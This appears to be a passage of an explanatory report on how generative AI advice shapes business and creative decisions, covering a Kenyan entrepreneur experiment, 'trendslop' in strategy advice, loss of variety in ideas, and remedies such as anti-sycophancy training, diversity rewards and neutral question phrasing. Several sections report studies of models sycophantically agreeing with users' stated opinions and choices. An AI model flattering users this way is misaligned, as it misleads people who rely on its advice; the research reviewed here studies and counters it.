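The peer group may have benefited from disagreement. People who hear a range of forecasts learn how uncertain the answer is, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as the diversity identity shows. Executives who each ask the same assistant may get similar answers. But no executives spent the time reconsidering their forecasts alone, so the experiment can't show how much that would have changed them. It also used versions of ChatGPT from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may give more guarded answers about share prices.

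### One adviser, higher and lower profits

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs who, unlike the consultants and executives, had to live with the results of their decisions. Half, chosen at random, could message a business adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a Kenyan business mentor, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The researchers then tracked the revenues and profits of all the businesses.

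Otis and colleagues could not establish an average effect of the assistant, but results differed between stronger and weaker businesses. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the experiment gained just over 15% from the assistant, while those who had been doing poorly did about 8% worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 3.5%, which is hard to detect among businesses whose takings vary a lot.

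A business making 1,000 shillings a day would make about 1,150 instead, and one making 400 would make about 368. The gap between them would grow from 600 to about 782 shillings a day.

The researchers found that stronger and weaker entrepreneurs differed in which suggestions they selected and how they carried them out. Neither the questions they asked nor the advice they received explained the gap. The stronger ones apparently had the judgement to tell which advice suited their business.

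This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself, because the researchers could randomly assign access to the assistant but not judgement. Entrepreneurs with more successful businesses may also have had more cash, better locations or more loyal customers, any of which could make the same advice easier to carry out.

At BCG, by contrast, the weaker consultants gained most from GPT-4 on the shoe tasks. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe similar results from customer support, where AI mainly helped less skilled workers. The results may differ because an assistant reduces the gap between stronger and weaker users when it does the skilled part of the work, and may widen it when it leaves that part to them. GPT-4 could write a press release that a weak writer could submit almost unchanged. It could also give a shopkeeper ten ideas, but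 she still had to choose one, pay for it and persuade customers to respond.

The Kenyan experiment is stronger evidence about business results than any laboratory task, because it measured real revenues and profits. It covers only small businesses in one country, though, with an assistant built on a model from 2023. A current model might give weaker entrepreneurs safer advice, or ask first what they could afford. But if these entrepreneurs struggle to choose between reasonable suggestions, better suggestions may not solve the problem.

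### What larger companies report

In February 2026 Fortune reported on a National Bureau of Economic Research study of 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90% of firms said that AI had made no difference to their employment or productivity over the previous three years.

About two-thirds of the executives used AI, but only for around 1.5 hours a week. If it doubled their speed during that time, they would gain another 1.5 hours' worth of work, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Few people would notice such a gain in a company's results, and an executive who believes that AI has changed nothing cannot compare her company with an identical one that doesn't use it. METR's experiment with software developers showed that people can misjudge the effect of AI even on their own work.

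The survey also asked about employment and productivity, which are poor measures of decision quality. An assistant that talks an executive out of a bad acquisition could save her company a lot of money without making anyone more productive. The executives expect larger effects in future, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%. These forecasts imply that companies would need about 0.6% less labour.

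### Strategy advice that follows fashion

If many managers ask an assistant which strategy to follow, they may all get the same fashionable answer. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, tested seven leading models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model had to choose between two options in each of seven dilemmas, and answered each dilemma 50 times.

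| One option | The opposite |
|---|---|
| Explore new markets | Get more out of the existing business |
| Centralise decisions | Let local managers decide |
| Improve results this quarter | Invest for the long term |
| Compete with rivals | Collaborate with them |
| Innovate radically | Improve step by step |
| Offer something different at a higher price | Sell a standard product cheaply |
| Replace workers with technology | Use technology to help workers do more |

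Most models recommended the same option in most dilemmas. They overwhelmingly advised companies to offer something different, and they consistently recommended helping workers over replacing them. They also nearly always recommended prioritising the long term, however urgent the company's immediate problem. The researchers call this tendency to recommend whatever is fashionable "trendslop". The models clearly split only on whether to pursue new markets or focus on the existing business.

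The researchers then tried to change ChatGPT's answers in more than 30,000 further trials. In about half, they varied the prompt. They told ChatGPT that it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised it a reward. In the other half, they varied the description of the company, from a technology start-up to a traditional construction firm.

| Change | Effect on the share of answers that matched ChatGPT's usual preference |
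|---|---|
| Different prompts, for being different and helping workers | Fell by less than 2% |
| Different prompts, for the other five dilemmas | Moved by 22% on average, up or down |
| Reversing the order of the options (the main cause of the 22%) | Fell by 19% |
| Adding details about the company | Moved by 11% on average, up or down |

The order of the options gives no information about the company, so this effect is a fault, like the influence of Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. A manager could get different advice depending on which option she typed first.

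It is harder to say whether the other preferences are mistakes. Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split as neutral, but that would be bad advice if one option suits most companies. The lamp maker, for example, can't produce lamps as cheaply as a large factory, so an assistant would probably be right to tell her to offer something different. A business description should change the recommendation only if it contains a reason to change it. The most convincing test would use companies for which experts agree that the unfashionable option is better, such as a manufacturer with the lowest costs in its industry and customers who care only about price.

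Romasanta and colleagues point out that Walmart and Costco grew very large by keeping costs low, and argue that the internet contains far more posts praising originality than stories about efficient supply chains. This explanation fits how models learn to favour familiar answers, but the researchers did not test it against the models' training data. The wording of the options may also have influenced the models' answers. The researchers call selling a cheap, standard product "commoditization", a word most managers use for something they want to avoid. "Cost leadership" describes much the same strategy and sounds far more attractive.

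When ChatGPT didn't have to choose, it often recommended both options. The researchers warn that a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up as neither. But for some of the dilemmas, a mixture is sensible. Many companies improve their current products while developing new ones, and a manager might reasonably object to having to choose between the two.

### From the same advice to similar companies

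Romasanta and colleagues measured only what models recommend. A manager may ignore the advice, lack the money to follow it or have a board that prefers something else. In the Kenyan experiment, differences in advice did not explain why some businesses gained and others lost, so an assistant's advice is a poor predictor of what owners will do with it.

Companies that follow the same advice may not become alike. If an assistant tells a thousand lamp makers to offer something different, one may turn to recycled glass and another to lamps for children's bedrooms. They will converge if they then ask the assistant for a distinctive idea and many of them get the same mushroom lamp. The strategy could increase variety, while letting the assistant choose how to carry it out reduces it. BCG's result for shoe ideas supports the claim that delegating this choice reduces variety, but those ideas came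 from employees of one company doing an exercise. BCG expects a similar loss of variety between companies that use the same AI for the same tasks, although its experiment did not measure this.

To find out whether assistants are making companies' strategies more alike, researchers would need to compare the companies' products, prices and investments before and after they began using assistants. They would also need data on similar companies that used assistants less, because companies in an industry copy one another anyway and may all respond to the same recession or change in the law.

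Competition may limit any convergence. Suppose 100 lamp makers serve 1,000 customers, of whom 600 want a distinctive lamp and 400 want a cheap one. Both groups are equally profitable per customer, and each is split evenly among the makers who offer what it wants.

| Sellers of distinctive lamps | Sellers of cheap lamps | Customers per distinctive seller | Customers per cheap seller |
|---|---|---|---|
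| 60 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 75 | 25 | 8 | 16 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.7 | 40 |

If assistants persuade 90 of the sellers to make distinctive lamps, the ten who ignore the advice get six times as many customers each. Others would then have a strong reason to switch to cheap lamps, but they will do so only if they can see how well those lamps are selling and can afford to change. A seller who has already spent her savings on hand-blown glass may have to keep making distinctive lamps.

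## What reduces these effects

Developers can change how they train a model or what its interface prompts people to do. Users can reword their requests, and organisations can vary the assistants their staff consult. Each remedy targets only some of the four processes, and a few may make another worse.

### Training a model to agree less

The lamp maker needs an assistant that changes its recommendation when she mentions a new cost, but not when she just repeats her price. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (*Pressure, What Pressure?*, 2026) trained five models to do this with five separate rewards, including one for resisting pressure and one for factual accuracy. Separate rewards matter because a model rewarded only for holding its position would learn to ignore good objections too. On a test in which the user suggests an answer, sycophancy fell by up to 17 points, although the training had included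 no such pressure.

Training has also reduced sycophancy in an assistant that people use. Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance for Claude Opus 4.7 and reports that its rate of sycophancy in such conversations is half that of Opus 4.6, with improvements in other domains too. If the older model's rate was close to the 25% that Willison quoted for relationships, about one in eight of these conversations would still be sycophantic. The two models may differ in other ways, so the new data may not explain the whole reduction.

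Deleting sycophantic examples from the training data may not reduce sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied training on pairs of answers written by other models. The trained model's sycophancy depended on how sycophantic those models were, even though none of the examples contained sycophantic agreement. Filtering failed unless the researchers removed a large part of the data, because the signal was spread thinly across it.

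Correcting the reward model gives uneven results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports an attempt to remove the part of a reward model's internal signal that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing. On maths problems, one small reward model had switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one 59.6% of the time, and the correction cut this to 42.2%. Another model's rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, though that model improved on three other tests.

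### Rewarding variety as well as quality

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a training method meant to stop models from converging on a single answer. The model writes several answers to the same request. A second model identifies which answers mean the same thing, and the training multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

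Suppose a model suggests four lamp themes, two of which are versions of the mushroom lamp:

| Theme | Quality | Share of other answers that differ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| Mushroom, reworded | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| Lighthouse | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tax return | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The lighthouse now earns more than the mushroom. The tax return earns little because being unusual can't make up for being bad.

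The researchers compared DARLING with training on quality alone. They measured variety by counting distinct answers to the same request, and quality by how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers over those in a standard set.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Original model | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| | Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
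| Llama 70B | Original model | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| | Quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING improved both measures, perhaps because a model that tries more kinds of answer during training finds more good ones. But the quality scores come from an LLM, and human readers might judge differently.

In one example, a user asked the model to choose one shop to try first for a leather wallet, without giving its reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times it was asked. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but each answer came with a long justification despite the user's instruction.

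Making one model more varied may do little to make different models less alike. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) describes adjusting a model's weights to get more unusual answers. This method reduced the similarity between models by 3.3% for sentence-length answers and 6.3% for paragraphs.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Users can get more variety from an existing model with a method that Zhang and colleagues call verbalised sampling. The lamp maker would write, "Suggest five themes for my next lamp, with the probability of each," instead of asking for one theme. She can also ask only for themes with a probability below 10%, which moves the suggestions further from the model's most common answers.

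A model asked for one answer tends to give its most typical one. Verbalised sampling asks for a range of answers instead, and the most typical reply to that request is a varied list. In one test, three direct requests for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye" all produced stories about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalised sampling, the stories were about an email from a departing friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

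Across creative writing tasks, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did, by a measure based on embeddings. In one model, it preserved about 67% of the variety the base model had before post-training, compared with 24% for direct requests. People who rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also noticed a difference:

| Task | One answer at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
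|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list achieved 93% of the gain, so the probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalised sampling did no better than asking for all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. The plain request is therefore worth trying first, although the ratings suggest probabilities help with stories.

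Zhang and colleagues found that the basic version somewhat lowered writing quality, particularly with smaller models. The user also has to read five answers and choose one. If every lamp maker picks the theme with the highest probability, they may all choose the mushroom again.

### Making users think before they accept an answer

Some interfaces interrupt people before they can accept an AI's advice, a technique called cognitive forcing. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that this reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but that people often found the most effective designs frustrating.

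Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Such people were also more likely to follow wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, so forcing may not help the people who need it most.

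In the earlier experiments on the order of advice, requiring users to answer before seeing the advice had small or uncertain benefits. Delaying the advice demands less of users, but it helps only if they use the time to form a view.

Other designs change the LLM's advice itself. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three such changes on two sets of difficult questions, one from the US law school admission test.

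| Change | Effect on reliance | Time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent disclaimer | More appropriate reliance on the law school questions | No significant increase |
| Highlighting words the model was unsure of | Less over-reliance only | Increased |
| Removing the direct answer | Less over-reliance only | Increased |

Reducing over-reliance doesn't always help, because people may also start rejecting good advice. The Behavioural Insights Team's reflective assistant, which also withheld answers, was less effective against a random anchor than the ordinary assistant, which could tell users the fact in question.

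*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that force reflection. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to imagine its most important step failing, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompt.

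People prompted to look for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and people prompted to imagine a failure accepted the most, but neither group differed clearly from the group with no prompt. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions prompt reduced the odds of accurate feedback by 55% compared with no prompt. The paper's conclusion was that this prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively, but this holds only in comparison with the failure prompt, and the adjusted analysis reversed even that ranking.

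The prompts did not noticeably increase the effort people reported. Participants considered the failure prompt more helpful, although those who used it had accepted faulty drafts most often, so their preferences were a poor guide to what worked. Dropout may also have affected the results. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, yet 60 finished without a prompt and only 45 with the assumptions prompt. Dislike of the extra work can't fully explain this gap, because 59 finished with both prompts.

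Pay and immediate feedback helped people reject wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but few everyday decisions come with either.

### Keeping one's own view out of the request

Users can avoid some sycophancy by asking a question instead of stating an opinion. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into ten statements of varying certainty. Two LLMs then graded the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy on a 0 to 15 scale.

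Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale. Statements of conviction ("I am convinced that...") drew the most. Part of this gap follows from the definition of sycophancy, because a neutral question gives the assistant no opinion to agree with.

The researchers also tested ways of handling a statement after the user has made it. The table shows their estimates, converted to changes in the odds of a higher sycophancy score.

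| Instruction | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Don't be sycophantic | −46% |
| Rephrase the statement as a question, then answer it | −62% |
| Have a separate model rephrase it first | −81% |

The last version probably works best because the answering model never receives the user's opinion. It needs at most one extra call to a model. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, cautions that the study covered only single replies to artificial prompts on topics with no clear right answer.

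Some questions still reveal what the user wants to hear. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. The models could answer only yes or no, and Parikh asked about both options in each decision so that a model's own preference would cancel out.

| Request | Average share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
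| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% |
| Luna is the better choice, right? | 41% |
| Luna is the better choice, maybe? | 68% |
| I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice? | about 72% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% |

The models often answered yes for both names when asked neutral-sounding questions such as "Should I go with Luna?" The lamp maker would therefore do better to ask "What should I charge?" than "Should I charge £100?"

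Sounding unsure doesn't reliably help either. In Parikh's test, nearly every model agreed more often with the tentative "maybe?" than with the confident "right?", whereas Dubois and colleagues found that agreement rose with the user's certainty. The word "right?" may explain the difference. Many recent models have become less likely to agree when a request ends with it, but they still agree when the same preference is worded differently. Compared with the plain question, Claude Fable 5 said yes 32 percentage points less often to "right?" and 14 points more often to "maybe?". Parikh warns that a test built around one phrase could make models trained on similar requests appear to be no longer sycophantic.

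If the lamp maker hides her £100 estimate from the assistant, she also withholds the information it contains about her customers. She can still use that information by giving the assistant the facts behind her estimate and then combining the two prices herself.

If she has already revealed her view, she can ask for the opposing case. This should help balance the extra arguments that assistants tend to raise for the user's side, though in Batista and Griffiths' number task, contradicting people's guesses had no clear advantage over confirming them. An assistant asked for objections will usually find some, so she should judge them on their merits and not treat their existence as evidence that £100 is wrong.

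### Prompts against fixation

People who want new ideas can tell the assistant to avoid obvious ones. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts on five models, using 81 design problems such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online. Some prompts followed established creativity methods step by step. Others asked for "wild" ideas, or told the model to sort its ideas into categories and then think of some outside them.

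All the methods produced more novel ideas than the two control prompts, and short, direct instructions often beat elaborate ones. But the researchers measured novelty as distance from the control prompts' ideas, which put those prompts at a disadvantage. They also did not have people judge whether the ideas were useful.

Novel ideas can still resemble one another. Adding a surprising adjective to the problem made ideas more novel but less varied. Under all the prompts, ideas from the five models stayed similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. A lamp maker who asks for a wild theme may avoid the mushroom lamp but get the same suggestion as other sellers who did so, such as a lamp with an app.

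### Varying the advice across a group

In Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, every request for an idea sent GPT-4 the same short prompt. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) describes an extension in which an AI model wrote 300 plots in the roles of ten different personas, and some writers had access to them. Those writers' stories were as varied as stories by people working alone, and there was some evidence that they were more varied when writers received a single plot. This suggests that the original loss of variety came partly from the identical prompts. The method needs few resources, but somebody has to make sure that different users get different personas.

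In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues gave some writers two specialised assistants instead of one. For a creative essay, for example, one assistant commented on imagination and the other on structure. The analysis covered 247 people, who each wrote two short essays.

| Assistance | Similarity of ideas | Gain in essay quality (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
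| None | 0.735 | – |
| One general assistant | 0.748 | +0.33 |
| Two specialised assistants | 0.737 | +0.23 |

Giving writers two assistants instead of one appeared to remove nearly all of the small rise in similarity, but the evidence is weak. If one and two assistants had the same effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about one experiment in 15. Writers with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often than writers with one, and they found the support less helpful.

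The pair was always Claude and ChatGPT, so the experiment can't separate the effect of different roles from that of different models. Writers with one assistant were randomly given either Claude or ChatGPT, and their ideas still became more alike, which suggests that splitting a group between two models isn't enough to prevent this.

A team that uses different models can expect a similarly modest benefit, because models from different companies produce many of the same ideas and mistakes. The team also has to spend time comparing the answers.

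### When remedies conflict

Training an assistant to agree less could lead people to follow it more often when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant is wrong 20% of the time and users follow half of its wrong answers, so they adopt a mistake in 10% of cases. If better training cuts its errors to 15%, but users then trust it more and follow 80% of its wrong answers, they adopt a mistake in 12% of cases. This risk is hypothetical, but Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers. Users could instead follow it less, since those in Naveed and Fain's experiment gave the objective version their lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction.

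Requiring people to answer first can conflict with hiding their views from the assistant. If the interface passes the lamp maker's answer of £100 to the assistant, she has given it an opinion to agree with. The interface should instead record her answer without sending it to the assistant, then show her both answers side by side.

Variety can also reduce quality. Writers with two assistants gained slightly less in quality than writers with one, although chance could explain the difference. Training with DARLING can improve both, even on competition maths, where answers are either right or wrong. Models trained with it solved more problems both on the first attempt and when allowed several. But variety in the answers users finally receive is useful only for some requests. It helps when different lamp makers ask for themes, but not when they ask a question with one correct answer, such as one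 about sales tax.
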